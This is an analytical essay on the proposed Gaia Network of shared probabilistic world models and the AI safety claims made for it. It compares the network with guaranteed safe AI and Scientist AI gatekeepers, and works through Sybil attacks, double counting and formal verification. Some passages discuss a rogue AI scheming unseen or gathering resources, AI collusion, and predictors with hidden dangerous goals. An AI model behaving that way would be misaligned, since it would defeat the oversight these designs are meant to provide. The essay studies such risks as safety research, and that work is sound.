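# The Safety and Governance Benefits Claimed for Rafael Kaufmann's Gaia Network

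## What the Gaia Network is and what benefits are claimed for it

The Gaia Network is a proposed open network of probabilistic models, each describing how one part of the world behaves, such as a farm or a food company's supply chain. People, organisations and AI systems would consult the models before acting, and the models would share what they learn from new data. The idea comes from Rafael Kaufmann, whose company Digital Gaia makes decision software for farmers and conservation projects. He and his co-author Roman Leventov claim that the network, most of which is still at the design stage, would make advanced AI safer.

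Before the Gaia Network, Kaufmann wrote a 2021 paper with Pranav Gupta and Jacob Taylor on how groups come to act intelligently, reprinted in the collection *Applying the Free-Energy Principle to Complex Adaptive Systems*. The paper uses active inference, a theory in which an agent revises its beliefs and chooses its actions to shrink the gap between its model and the world. In 2023 Kaufmann and the Digital Gaia team published a whitepaper describing an architecture for "planetary-scale decision support and automation". That December, Kaufmann and Leventov (2023) made the case for the network's AI safety benefits to AI safety researchers in a forum post, *Gaia Network: a practical, incremental pathway to Open Agency Architecture*. A second post, *Gaia Network: An Illustrated Primer* (2024), added worked examples in January. Kaufmann then gave a talk, *Gaia: Distributed planetary-scale AI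 safety*, which is listed first among the past sessions in Horizon Events' *Announcing the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars* (2024). The organisers had started the series that year as the Provable AI Safety Seminars.

Kaufmann and Leventov wrote the first post in response to Open Agency Architecture, a proposal by the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple ("davidad"). Under that plan, developers would use AI systems just short of general intelligence to build a detailed simulation of the world, train an AI inside it, and prove formally that the AI respects broad human preferences and avoids catastrophe. Kaufmann and Leventov share this aim, but object that the plan sets out idealised requirements without specifying who would build the system, with what tools, or why anyone would take part. They propose the Gaia Network as an incremental path, starting with existing software and incentives and adding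 rigour as the mathematics matures.

### One farm on the network

Kaufmann and Leventov compare the Gaia Network to the Web, with models in place of pages and a Gaia protocol in place of HTTP. The protocol would be a common set of operations for publishing a model, finding others, exchanging updates and asking what a plan would probably lead to. It would require members only to specify what each model is about (which farm, which data feeds, which controls) and to express its claims as probabilities that at least approximately follow the rules of Bayesian inference. Members would not have to agree on the models' contents. Rival models of the same subject would coexist, like the Web's many pages on maize rather than Wikipedia's single article, and users would pick whichever predicts best for them.

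The *Illustrated Primer* uses an imaginary farm, Ada's Acres, to show how the parts fit together. The farm covers 30,000 hectares of the US Midwest. Its soil is getting poorer, its weeds resist more herbicides and its weather has turned volatile, so the manager is considering regenerative farming, which rebuilds the soil. The farm has a world model, a mathematical description of its fields that predicts the effects of a given action. Once on the network, that model is a Gaia agent, the authors' term for a member tied to one specific part of the world. A Gaia agent can also recommend actions or take them.

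Some quantities in the farm's model are local, such as this year's yield in one field, while others are general, such as how much a new maize strain raises yields anywhere. An annotation in the code links each general quantity to an entry in a shared dictionary, the Gaia Ontology, so that the quantity has the same meaning in models built by strangers.

Before the season's data arrive, the farm needs a prior for each of these quantities, a probability distribution for what it could be. It queries the network, which returns a pooled distribution, a weighted combination of the conclusions of other farms and scientific studies about the same quantity. After the harvest, the farm uses Bayes' rule to turn the prior into a posterior, the distribution that takes the new data into account. It publishes its posteriors for the shared quantities but not its raw records. Other members can use those posteriors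 in their own priors, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the quantity is the extra yield from a crop rotation. The pooled distribution has a mean of 1.0 tonne per hectare and a standard deviation of 0.5. The estimate from Ada's own fields is 1.4, with a standard error of 0.5. Because the two sources are equally precise, the posterior mean is halfway between them, at 1.2, and the posterior standard deviation is smaller, at about 0.35.

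How much was the imported prior worth to Ada? The network's proposed measure is free energy reduction, which is how much a piece of information improved the receiver's model. Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI*, work through the standard mathematics. If x stands for the unknown quantities, o for the observations and q for the model's current belief about x, the free energy is

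F(q) = E_q[ln q(x) − ln p(x, o)] = D_KL(q(x) ‖ p(x|o)) − ln p(o).

The D_KL term measures how far the belief is from the correct posterior. The term −ln p(o) is large when the model gave the observations a low probability. On the simplest reading, Ada's model can compute F for the same harvest with and without the imported prior, and credit the difference to the contributors. F would have been about 1.87 with a vague prior (mean 0, standard deviation 2) and is 0.73 with the pooled prior, a reduction of 1.14 nats, the natural-logarithm unit of information.

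Each member would run its own trust model, which estimates how reliable a source is and sets that source's weight in the pooled distribution. A crude trust model might add up how useful other members have found a source, while a more elaborate one could check credentials, inspect code or search for signs of fraud. Two farms could therefore ask about the same quantity on the same day and get different answers. Kaufmann and Leventov expect these differences to fade as evidence about sources accumulates, and they argue that the network as a whole would converge on the truth.

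The manager uses the network mostly through a decision engine, software that queries its models to compare the likely results of possible actions. It can simulate any mix of seeds, products and practices on Ada's land and estimate next season's yield and chance of crop failure, as well as soil health and herbicide resistance years later. A food company that buys from hundreds of such farms could run the same kind of query across all of them if the farms gave it access.

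### The claims

The claim most directly about AI safety is that the network could act as a gatekeeper, a system that estimates the risk of an AI system's proposed action or policy and can block or change it. As it does for Ada's manager, a decision engine would simulate an AI agent's proposed action, assign probabilities to the outcomes, and weigh them against the preferences and safety constraints that users had already recorded for their own purposes. Yoshua Bengio, the deep learning researcher, had proposed a single comprehensive "AI scientist" for this role, and the *Illustrated Primer* presents the network as a distributed version of it.

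Auditors could check such a verdict against its records. In Kaufmann and the team's design, the software ends each round of inference by recording the model, the conditions under which it ran and the resulting changes of belief in a signed database that allows additions but not deletions. Anyone with access could rerun the computation. For private data, the team suggests random audits or zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to show that a computation is correct without revealing its inputs. The design assumes that people can interpret the models' parameters. This is mostly not possible with neural networks, which the *Illustrated Primer* leaves to a later article. The Gaia Network gatekeeper is still only a design. Walters and colleagues tested gatekeepers in a driving simulation that did not use the network.

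The same records are supposed to provide accountability. They would include each claim's provenance (where it came from and what computation produced it) and a running account of credit. Beneath the first post, Kaufmann gave examples of what farm software should be able to justify, such as why it assumed that a hectare captured so many tons of soil carbon this year, or why it recommended soybeans with an alfalfa rotation over maize alone. Credit would depend on how much a contribution reduced free energy, so a foundation could look up which studies had most reduced other people's uncertainty and award a prize on that basis. The whitepaper also mentions Shapley values, a game theory method that divides a joint result according to what each participant adds, averaged over every order in which they could have joined. Each receiver measures the benefit on its own scale, so members would still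 need exchange rates between fields. Kaufmann and Leventov describe the step from private accounts to prices as unfinished work.

They also claim that the network would spread control through the plurality already built into its design. Whoever knows a domain best hosts its model, rivals compete on how well they predict, and each member sets its own weights. No central body certifies the truth, and members need not reach the global consensus that a blockchain enforces. Observation, modelling and action would happen in many small loops, each connected to the farm or factory it describes. They think this would be more robust than one loop for the whole of civilisation, because every model would be continually tested against reality with little delay.

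Their largest claim concerns collective sensemaking, the process by which groups work out together what is happening and what to do. Digital Gaia's *A planetary AI copilot network to overcome the Metacrisis* adopts the writer Daniel Schmachtenberger's view that fast technology and short-term competition push the world towards either chaotic breakdown or authoritarian control imposed to prevent it. The *Illustrated Primer* calls these outcomes chaos and totalitarianism. Connected models would show how problems in separate domains share causes, and decision engines would help parties draft and monitor contracts and treaties. A food company's engine might look for supply contracts that reconcile the company's goals with those of its farmers. Kaufmann and Leventov concede that the tools would not by themselves settle conflicts of power and interest. Collective sensemaking is the part of the proposal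 furthest from working software. Digital Gaia illustrates it with a story about a community farm in Mexico whose model is one of 600 million on the network's agricultural branch alone.

The *Illustrated Primer* says nobody would have to pay separately for a world model good enough to check AI systems. Farmers and food companies would supply models and preferences because they wanted better decisions, scientists would do so because they wanted credit, and AI safety would be a "fringe benefit". None of the components is specific to safety. The *Primer* says the scheme needs only the motives that already drive business and research, plus "some cheap work" on infrastructure, modelling and tools for developers.

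The first post adds a fallback under the heading "Civilisational safety net". Kaufmann and Leventov argue that even if the network never became a full gatekeeper, a rogue AI would find it harder to gather resources or scheme unseen once a significant share of economic activity ran through transparent shared models. They also rely on built-in mechanisms against collusion, which do not exist yet. Under the LessWrong version of the *Illustrated Primer*, someone replying for the authors told a reader that neither collusion detection nor trust modelling had been developed, and called them "a research bet, not a 100% certainty".

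### The plan for growth and the state of the project

Kaufmann and Leventov set out a theory of change in three steps:

1. Design the architecture and incentives so that the network grows and, as it grows, converges on a truthful world model and resists manipulation.
2. Get it to grow, while monitoring truthfulness and resilience and adjusting its governance.
3. Argue for people and AI systems to rely on it more, on the strength of the evidence gathered in the second step.

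The order matters because nobody is supposed to rely on the network for safety until it has a track record. It also creates a cold-start problem. One of the authors admitted in the comments that joining a nearly empty network would bring little or no advantage, and thought that separate companies might first build their own models and only later see the value of a shared protocol. In reply to a sceptic on the Effective Altruism Forum, Leventov agreed that the project's chances of success were low and that it was not feasible without massive help from AI tools.

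The whitepaper reports a first generation of the architecture in which the agents act as "copilots" that advise humans. In the first half of 2023, Digital Gaia built and piloted Fangorn, a prototype for land use. Kaufmann wrote afterwards that two important pieces, the free-energy economics and the trust models, had been neither fully implemented nor validated. The *Illustrated Primer* says in a footnote that the network is not yet running on a large scale. Its LessWrong version lists existing components, including Ocean Protocol and DefraDB for decentralised computing and data management, and marks a public Fangorn platform as "coming soon". It also mentions a Gaia Consortium of organisations and individuals, and two student research projects.

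By February 2025, the project's affiliations had changed. Walters and colleagues list Kaufmann at Primordia, a company in Portugal, and two of his co-authors at Gaia Lab in Germany. In a footnote, they disclose that some of them have ties to the Gaia Protocol. For the protocol itself, they cite only Kaufmann and Leventov's work from 2023 and 2024, evidently the two forum posts, although Kaufmann and Leventov had promised a complete paper and an engineering roadmap in the first post.

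Gaia Lab has since described itself twice in the directory of ErUM-Data-Hub, a German network for data-intensive physics. In March 2025 the *GAIA Lab* entry expanded the name as "General AI Agents" and mentioned responsible decision-making at scale. The newer entry, *Gaia Lab*, last edited on 8 July 2025, returns to the original idea of a safe global network of communicating world models. It describes the protocol as something "we will establish". As of December 2026, no later paper, software release or deployment by Kaufmann, Primordia or Gaia Lab has come to light.

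## Would shared records make the network's knowledge trustworthy?

Nearly every benefit claimed for the Gaia Network depends on its members being able to tell good contributions from bad ones. Kaufmann and Leventov argue that they could, because each Gaia agent would leave an audit trail and because the network as a whole would move towards the truth even if some members tried to corrupt it. The audit trail uses well-understood cryptography and could work well for a limited purpose. The argument about truth is much weaker, and researchers who study networks of learners have found several ways it could fail.

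### What an audit could establish

In the whitepaper's design, the software computes each record's identifier from its contents, so changing any number in the model, the run conditions or the belief update would change the identifier. Signatures on individual fields link each entry to whoever made it. Kaufmann and his team conclude that Gaia agents could reuse one another's beliefs on a "zero-trust" basis, without relying on anyone's reputation.

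Shared records would let others check the computation behind a result. Suppose a farmer publishes a posterior for the yield gain from a crop rotation. An auditor with access can rerun the model to confirm that the recorded inputs give the published result, and can check that the farmer signed it. A zero-knowledge proof could confirm the same things without revealing private data. But if the farmer invented the harvest figures, the yield monitor was out of calibration, or the model left out rainfall, the rerun will reproduce the wrong result.

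Privacy makes this worse, because an outsider without the raw data cannot check whether a neighbour's harvest records look made up. In the *Illustrated Primer*, Kaufmann acknowledges that this creates trust problems and leaves the solution to a later article. Leventov told a reader that zero-knowledge computation was the only way to prove some things, such as a lack of deceit, without giving up privacy. Such a proof covers what happened to the data after someone entered them. To check the harvest itself, somebody would have to visit the farm or compare its records with an independent source such as satellite images.

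### Credit from a mistaken model

The receiver works out free energy reduction, and so a contributor's credit, with its own model. A bad model therefore gives bad marks.

Suppose the rotation really adds 1.0 tonne per hectare, but a blocked drain cancelled the gain on Ada's farm this year. Her model has no term for drainage, so its estimate of the gain from this harvest is 0, with a standard error of 0.3. Two studies then arrive, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The honest study's estimate is 1.0 and the worthless study's is 0. Relative to a vague prior (mean 0, standard deviation 2), the worthless study scores about +1.7 nats and the honest one about −2.1. A simple trust model would then lower the honest source's trust rating.

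As remedies, the designers suggest that a Gaia agent could keep a report that scored badly and rescore it as more data came in. It could also run rival models and weight each by how well it had predicted the data, a method called Bayesian model averaging. Once Ada mends the drain, the honest study's score should recover. But if the field stays wet and none of her rival models includes drainage, the study will keep scoring badly.

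Timing also distorts credit, because a receiver scores each report when it arrives. The first of two equally good studies therefore gets most of the credit. The Shapley values suggested in the whitepaper would remove this effect, but they would also reward copying, because they would split the credit equally between a study and an exact copy of it.

*Gaia Network*, Kaufmann and Leventov's first post, lists credit assignment among the open questions. They do not know whether passing messages between agents is enough to assign credit well while avoiding "trapped priors", beliefs so strong that they bias how an agent interprets any evidence against them. Leventov doubts that trading free-energy credit would be enough on its own, and expects each domain to need its own engineering.

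### The convergence argument

Kaufmann and Leventov make a two-part case that the network would find the truth. First, they argue that shared knowledge will improve as long as members can filter out or ignore contamination, because members keep updating on new observations and any error that matters in practice will sooner or later contradict somebody's data. Second, filtering gets easier as knowledge improves. The records are append-only, so a false report cannot overwrite a true one, and Bayesian updating is reversible, so members can recalculate with less weight on suspect sources. On this view, even an organised campaign of false reports would only add noise. They also suggest that a greater variety of bad models would make the network more robust, much as exposure to germs trains an immune system.

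Each part assumes what the other is supposed to deliver. This is more fairly read as a feedback loop than as circular reasoning, but the loop can make the shared knowledge better or worse. A trust model that checks newcomers against that knowledge will mostly reject bad contributions if most of the knowledge is sound, but it will reject corrections if most of it is wrong. Trust models would also be models on the network, so an attacker could try to corrupt them too. The argument therefore depends on the network starting with enough honest members who have enough data of their own. Kaufmann and Leventov partly concede this when they make growth conditional on the network being at least moderately useful and trustworthy. They call the argument "heuristic" and say they prefer it to formal guarantees that rest on oversimplified assumptions.

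They also say it has the same structure as the explanation of why open-source software works. The comparison is only partly convincing. A programmer can run a patch and see the same day whether it fails, and a maintainer decides whether to accept it. Claims about crop yields can be tested only once a year, claims about soil carbon in 20 years can't be tested quickly, and the Gaia Network would have no maintainer.

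The authors concede an exception to reversibility. A model that gives the truth zero probability can never learn it from any evidence. Explicit Bayesian updating avoids this mistake, they write, but modellers routinely make it by choosing a structure too simple or rigid to express the right answer, as Ada did with drainage. They propose adding higher-level models that reason about which model suits the context. A related problem arises even when everyone is honest and computes correctly. *Federated Generalised Variational Inference* (2025) points out that when the model is wrong, the Bayesian posterior is a flawed target, so a network that approximated it perfectly could still settle on a poor answer.

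### Lies that do not average out

A simple calculation, which is not Gaia's algorithm, illustrates why "noise" is the wrong word for an organised campaign of false reports. The pooled mean weights each report by its precision (1 divided by the variance). Nine honest members report a mean of 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and the false reports all give 20.

| Reports in the pool | Pooled mean | Pooled standard deviation |
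|---|---|---|
| Nine honest reports | 5.0 | 0.33 |
| Plus one false report with standard deviation 0.1 | 18.8 | 0.10 |
| The same, with the false report's weight cut to 0.01 | 6.5 | 0.32 |
| Nine honest reports plus ten false ones with standard deviation 1 | 12.9 | 0.23 |

The lone liar succeeds by claiming to be very precise, and a trust model that discounts this claim undoes most of the damage. The ten false identities claim nothing unusual, and their errors all push the answer in the same direction, so they don't cancel as the pool grows, as random errors would. If the honest members and the false identities both doubled in number, the answer would stay at 12.9 and the margin of error would shrink.

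Removing the false reports restores the figure of 5 in every case, because the append-only record still contains the honest reports. Provenance would also show which farms had used the corrupted figure as a prior. Those farms would have to redo their calculations themselves, since only they hold the raw data. But members can roll back a lie only after they have identified its source, and in the last row an outsider sees only that nine members report 5 and ten report 20.

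In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many members. *Epistemic Typing as a PostgreSQL Table Access Method* (2026) examines four standard algorithms for deciding which of several conflicting sources to believe. In all four, the combined weight of false identities asserting the same value grows with their number. One of them, TruthFinder, bases trust on mutual agreement, so the false identities raise each other's trust. The simplest trust model in the *Illustrated Primer*, which adds up the credit that other members have given a source, would be vulnerable to the same attack.

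The *Primer* compares the network's sharing of posteriors to federated learning, in which members train a common model by exchanging updates instead of data. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested Sybil attacks, which use false members, in that setting. It scored the resulting model on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. With plain averaging, the score fell to 0.568 when a third of the members were false. Taking the median failed once false members were in the majority, because the median was then one of their values. Another defence, which gave no weight to members whose updates looked too alike, kept the score at 0.888 with 60% of members false. But after the attackers adapted, five of them raised their share of the total weight from about a third to all of it in 16 rounds.

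The same paper proposes an identity gate, a check on who may join. The Gaia Network could use one, but whoever ran it would hold some of the central control that Kaufmann and Leventov want to avoid.

Trust models can also use a source's record over time. In *Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks* (2025), each agent adds up its observations of how trustworthy a neighbour has been, which separates honest neighbours from malicious ones if the malicious ones attack often enough. A source that behaved well for years and lied once, when it stood to gain, could escape detection. *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2025) presents a method for estimating the probability that each contributor is honest without knowing how many are malicious. Gaia's developers could use parts of these methods in a trust model, but they have not yet built one. Kaufmann wrote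 that trust models were not crucial for a small, controlled pilot but would matter at scale "in the wild".

Stronger guarantees exist for networks that meet stricter conditions. In *Defending Non-Bayesian Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, Su and Vaidya (2016) considered colluding agents who know the whole system and can send different false messages to different neighbours. The learning rules then in use had no defence against such agents, because honest agents mixed every message they received into their beliefs. Su and Vaidya's rules do defend against them, but each honest agent must know an upper limit on the number of faulty agents.

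Mitra, Richards and Sundaram (2019), in *A New Approach to Distributed Hypothesis Testing and Non-Bayesian Learning*, proposed a simpler rule. Each agent keeps a private belief based only on its own observations. For every hypothesis, it collects its neighbours' beliefs, discards the f highest and the f lowest, and takes the lowest value among those left and its own private belief. It then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Belief in a false hypothesis falls toward zero because some honest agents can rule it out from their own data, and their low beliefs spread to the others.

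In a simulation, nine agents chose among three hypotheses. From step 20, one adversary reported a 10% belief in the true hypothesis and 45% in each of the false ones. Agents that averaged their neighbours' beliefs failed to recover, while agents using the new rule identified the true hypothesis. The proof assumes at most f adversaries among any agent's neighbours, at least 2f + 1 agents able to tell each pair of hypotheses apart, and enough redundant connections to carry their findings to everyone else. A closed group of agricultural research stations might meet those conditions, but nobody knows f in an open network where anyone can create new members.

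### Counting the same evidence twice

Honest members can do similar damage by accident. Suppose two farms start from the same pooled prior, which has a precision of 4. Each adds data with a precision of 1 and publishes a posterior with a precision of 5. The combined precision should be 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, but multiplying the two posteriors as if they were independent gives 10, because it counts the prior twice. Subtracting the prior's precision once gives the correct result, 5 + 5 − 4 = 6.

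Double counting also keeps the combined estimate too close to the prior. Suppose the prior puts the gain from a rotation at 1.0, every farm's data point to 2.0, and each farm's posterior has a mean of 1.2. With 100 farms, the correct combined mean is 1.96. Multiplying the posteriors gives 1.2 with a standard deviation of only 0.04, which is near-certainty about a figure that the combined data contradict. The *Primer* describes pooling as a weighted average, or some other combination, of the parameters of the members' distributions. Averaging would avoid the false precision but still give a mean of 1.2.

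According to a footnote in the *Primer*, a scientist can switch off the imported prior to isolate what the new study adds. If all members published that contribution separately, others could combine the contributions without counting the prior again. In the basic design, however, members publish posteriors, which already include the prior.

Engineers who combine readings from separate sensors have long had to account for information the readings share. *Bayesian data fusion with shared priors* (2022) explains that whoever combines the results often doesn't know how each contributor used the prior. Ignoring shared information eventually leaves a whole network overconfident and wrong, a failure that *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) calls "rumor propagation" or data incest. Correcting for it exactly requires a record of where every piece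 of information came from, which is a strong argument for Gaia's provenance records.

The pedigree has to be complete, though. *Online Reputation and Polling Systems* (2015) gives an example in which a member never receives an early estimate directly, only later estimates from other members that include it. Without access to the original, the member cannot subtract the extra copies. Gaia members could have the same problem if some ledger entries are private.

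Even a complete record of where reports came from does not settle how much weight to give a second report from the same source. Kaufmann expects that as more farms join, their estimates will mostly corroborate each other and the uncertainty will narrow. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, shows how such narrowing can mislead. He had a language model produce reports from synthetic documents and combined the reports as if they were independent. With one report on a single document, the combined estimate's interval contained the true value in 94.0% of cases. With 32 reports on a single document, it did so in only 26.3%. When he kept the number of reports fixed and spread them over as many as 16 separate documents, the problem went away.

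The model also tended to repeat its mistakes, with a correlation of about 0.72 between the errors in its repeated readings. Under the formula m/(1 + ρ(m − 1)), where m is the number of reports and ρ the correlation, 32 such readings reduce reading error about as much as 1.4 independent ones. Screening out reports that looked alike did not help, because the filter was very sensitive to wording and hardly at all to the number of real sources behind the reports. Bara concludes that an aggregator needs provenance and assumptions about how much related reports depend on each other. This matters for the Gaia Network because its agents would take model components from a common library, so two farms with separate fields could make the same error.

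### When sharing helps a group

Another complication of collective sensemaking is that members learn from conclusions they helped to shape. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from Golub and Jackson's classic result that people in a large network who keep averaging one another's opinions can get arbitrarily close to the truth if influence is spread widely enough. This result favours Gaia's many small models over one central authority.

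Acemoglu and colleagues then add an AI aggregator that collects everyone's current beliefs, publishes a synthesis, and later collects the beliefs that its synthesis has influenced. Some ways of weighting these beliefs reliably improve learning across the networks the aggregator might face if it updates slowly enough, but almost no weighting does if it updates too quickly. Aggregators limited to one locality or topic improve learning in every environment in the model, and replacing them with a single global aggregator makes learning worse on at least one topic.

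A Gaia pool that takes in farms' posteriors and returns them as priors resembles this aggregator. The result is a reason to keep pools local and refresh them slowly, whereas in the *Primer*, the network eventually passes on every update, however small. The result applies only in part, because the people in the model receive only one private signal, at the start, while farms get a new harvest every year.

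Gaia members would also share models, and with them their ways of interpreting evidence. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides (2026), in *Contagious Misinterpretations*, illustrate the risk of sharing interpretations with a vaccination campaign. Some people expect an effective vaccine to keep almost every vaccinated person out of hospital, while others expect a clear reduction, so the same hospital figures can lead them to opposite conclusions. When people share these expectations along with their beliefs, the group settles on an interpretation close to that of its most influential members. This can correct a group that was heading for the wrong answer if the shared interpretation is accurate, but an inaccurate one can quickly make everyone confident in a hypothesis they would have rejected had they shared only their beliefs.

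In that model, nobody checks a reading against the data. Gaia agents would, and they could drop models that predicted badly. This is an advantage when a harvest shows whether a prediction was right. It would help much less with the global crises that Kaufmann and Leventov hope to address, because a treaty's outcome may take decades to appear and nobody can test the alternative.

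## How the network compares with centrally built and formally verified safety systems

Even if the Gaia Network's knowledge were sound, someone would still have to use it to decide what an AI system may do. Better-funded groups are working on that step. In most of their designs, one organisation builds the world model, or an AI system needs a mathematical guarantee before it may act.

### Three designs for a gatekeeper

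Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture belongs to a family of proposals called guaranteed safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines the family by three components: a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, a safety specification that states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces evidence that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

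Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI is the central "AI scientist" that the *Illustrated Primer* would replace with a network. LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal in 2025, is training a neural network to estimate how probable a statement about the world is, given its data. Software around this predictor would block another AI system's action if the estimated risk of harm were too high. In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million. It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

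| | Guaranteed safe AI, including Open Agency Architecture | Scientist AI | Gaia Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds the world model | Experts, with AI systems drafting much of it | One laboratory | Anyone who hosts a model, such as a farm or a scientist |
| What gets checked | The AI's policy or output, against a formal specification | The training method, then the estimated risk of each action | Each model's record of prediction, then the estimated risk of each action |
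| Resulting assurance | At best, a proof or a firm upper limit on the chance of a violation, if the world model is right | An argued limit on the chance that training produces a predictor with dangerous hidden goals | A risk estimate, with no limit on how wrong it may be |

LawZero published its safety case in July 2026. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a training method that rewards the predictor for explaining a fixed dataset and never for what happens after people act on its answers. It also keeps "someone claimed X" apart from "X is true", so that the predictor can learn from human writing without adopting the writers' goals. Their main theorem has the form

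P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, in any group with about the same training score. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the limit would be one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated false reassurances, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards such reassurances. Both claims rest on argument rather than measurement, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case resting on assumptions. The theorem also leaves open whether the data contain enough information to recognise a hazard.

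The Gaia Network would work on nearly the opposite principle. Kaufmann and Leventov's small loops tie each model to action, so whoever relies on a bad model soon suffers for it. Bengio sees a danger in this link, because a predictor that gains from the effects of its predictions has a reason to skew them.

I think each side is right about a different kind of claim.

A poor harvest gives a farm reason to correct its model of its own fields. It gives much less reason for honesty to a seed company that publishes an optimistic posterior for its own strain, since the company collects the sales and the farms bear the losses. The Gaia Network would have to detect such misleading posteriors with trust models and audits. Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody has selected the data to mislead, which can't be guaranteed in an open network.

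### Averaging over rival models

A gatekeeper that admits it may have the wrong model can average over several:

P(harm | action) = Σ P(model | data) × P(harm | action, model).

A proposed action might be assessed with two models. The first has a weight of 0.95 and gives a 0.1% chance of harm, while the second has a weight of 0.05 and gives a 50% chance. The weighted average is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 50%, or about 2.6%. A gatekeeper with a 1% limit would therefore block the action, even though it would allow it based on the first model alone. With these estimates, a weight of only about 0.018 on the second model would be enough to block the action.

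This is the "epistemic humility" that the *Primer* promises, and a network with many competing models looks well suited to it. But if no contributor has supplied the second model, the estimated risk is 0.1% and the action passes. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every potential effect that bears on the specification. That at least obliges its builders to look for missing hazards, while nobody on the Gaia Network would have that duty.

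The incentives don't obviously fill the gap either. A model of a disaster that has never happened may predict ordinary data just as well as rival models, so it would earn no credit for reducing free energy. Kaufmann's design also uses expected free energy, which measures the value of information by how much it should improve decisions. A disaster model could earn credit that way, but each receiver calculates the value from its own beliefs, so a receiver that assigns the disaster almost no probability would give the warning almost no credit.

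A more cautious gatekeeper could act on the worst credible model instead of the average. Dalrymple favours infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical framework that reasons about worst cases across a set of possible models. Kaufmann called it a red herring, but the first Gaia post leaves room to add it later. On an open network, however, anyone who got an alarming model accepted as credible could use the worst-case rule to veto a rival's plans.

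### Would the network inherit formal guarantees?

While drafting the design, Kaufmann and his collaborators claimed that the network would satisfy the conditions for Open Agency Architecture, and so inherit its formal guarantees, if it converged on the truth and resisted manipulation. The published post says only that the network could become equally formal "in the limit", if researchers develop the mathematics and people agree to use it.

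The stronger claim doesn't follow even if the convergence argument is correct. Suppose the dangerous one of the two models is correct but now starts with a weight of 0.1%, and each year's data are 1.2 times as probable under it as under its rival. Its weight grows every year, consistent with the convergence argument, but takes 16 years to pass 1.8%. Until then, the gatekeeper approves an action with a 50% chance of causing harm.

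Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10. A level 6 verifier would cover every case if it ran forever. Level 8 adds a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite run, and level 9 gives a sound upper limit on the probability of failure. They write that strong guarantees need level 8 or above. A decision engine that samples from the network's models would start at about level 6.

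The Gaia Network could bound the chance of harm more tightly for a fixed model. If 3,000 independent simulations of an action produce no harm, the chance of harm in that model is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. This bound covers only the error from running too few simulations. Error in the model itself shrinks as evidence arrives, but nobody knows in advance how fast.

Kaufmann and Leventov reply that formal guarantees are welcome where possible, but guarantees built on oversimplified models create false certainty. A calculation by Dalrymple and colleagues supports this concern. If a world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof covering n steps gives a real-world assurance of only (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 0.1% and 1,000 steps, that is 37%. A proof about a poor model is worth little, but the same errors would affect the Gaia Network's estimates, and a proof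 at least makes its assumptions explicit.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible, because an AI able to carry out elaborate dangerous plans must itself rely on accurate predictions. This is a decent reply to the claim that the world is too chaotic to model. It gives less reassurance that a gatekeeper would work, because the gatekeeper needs to recognise every route to harm, while an attacker needs to understand only one.

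### What cheaper proofs change

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that formal verification was slow and required highly specialised people, and they hoped AI would do much of it. AI has since made machine-checked proofs much easier to produce. As a result, Safeguarded AI, the programme Dalrymple started at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) to develop these ideas, has already changed direction.

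The programme had set aside £18 million for teams to train specialised AI for the work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had cancelled the competition because he expected general frontier models to gain many of the same abilities anyway. The money went to tools for writing, storing and checking formal models. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* announces that Dalrymple has since become a technical advisor, and Nora Ammann now directs the programme.

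The programme originally aimed, in part, to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. By May 2026, Ammann judged in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on this was less likely, and had redirected the programme towards making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme ends in late 2027.

Ammann writes that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend mostly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. If an AI system controlled fertiliser on Ada's farm, a prover might quickly show that, according to a model of the soil, the system will never let nitrogen runoff exceed a set limit. People would still have to find out whether the soil model holds in a flood and whether the limit protects the river.

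Formal verification is harder for some subjects than others. Engineers can state exactly what a piece of software should do, and formally verified components have withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter. For climate, epidemics and the economy, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim at consistency instead of correctness. A checker could then establish that the parts of a model fit together, but not that the model is true. Kaufmann and Leventov hope to help with these subjects, and their network would supply evidence that a proof cannot if it recorded how well rival models had predicted events.

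The two approaches could therefore work together. ARIA's planned tools would keep the history of each model, let many AI agents work on their own copies and merge the results. Since the tools are open source by default, the Gaia Network's builders could use them.

They would still need a specification, and the preferences and constraints that members record for their own business would leave gaps in it. For example, a town downstream of Ada's farm may have recorded nothing. Members' everyday constraints also may not cover rare catastrophes. Ammann's programme treats whose preferences count, and who may settle disagreements about acceptable risk, as research questions in their own right.

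### Does an AI system need grounding or constraints?

Kaufmann and Leventov disagreed about why advanced AI would need shared models. Kaufmann had written that AI decision-makers are blind to their wider context and so make confident mistakes. In December 2023, Leventov objected that people don't know what they don't know either. He argued that Kaufmann's criticism fits a narrow system that optimises sales and has no concept of customers' wellbeing. But somebody could tell a general AI running a company that its customers were suffering, he argued, and it could take this into account as a human chief executive would.

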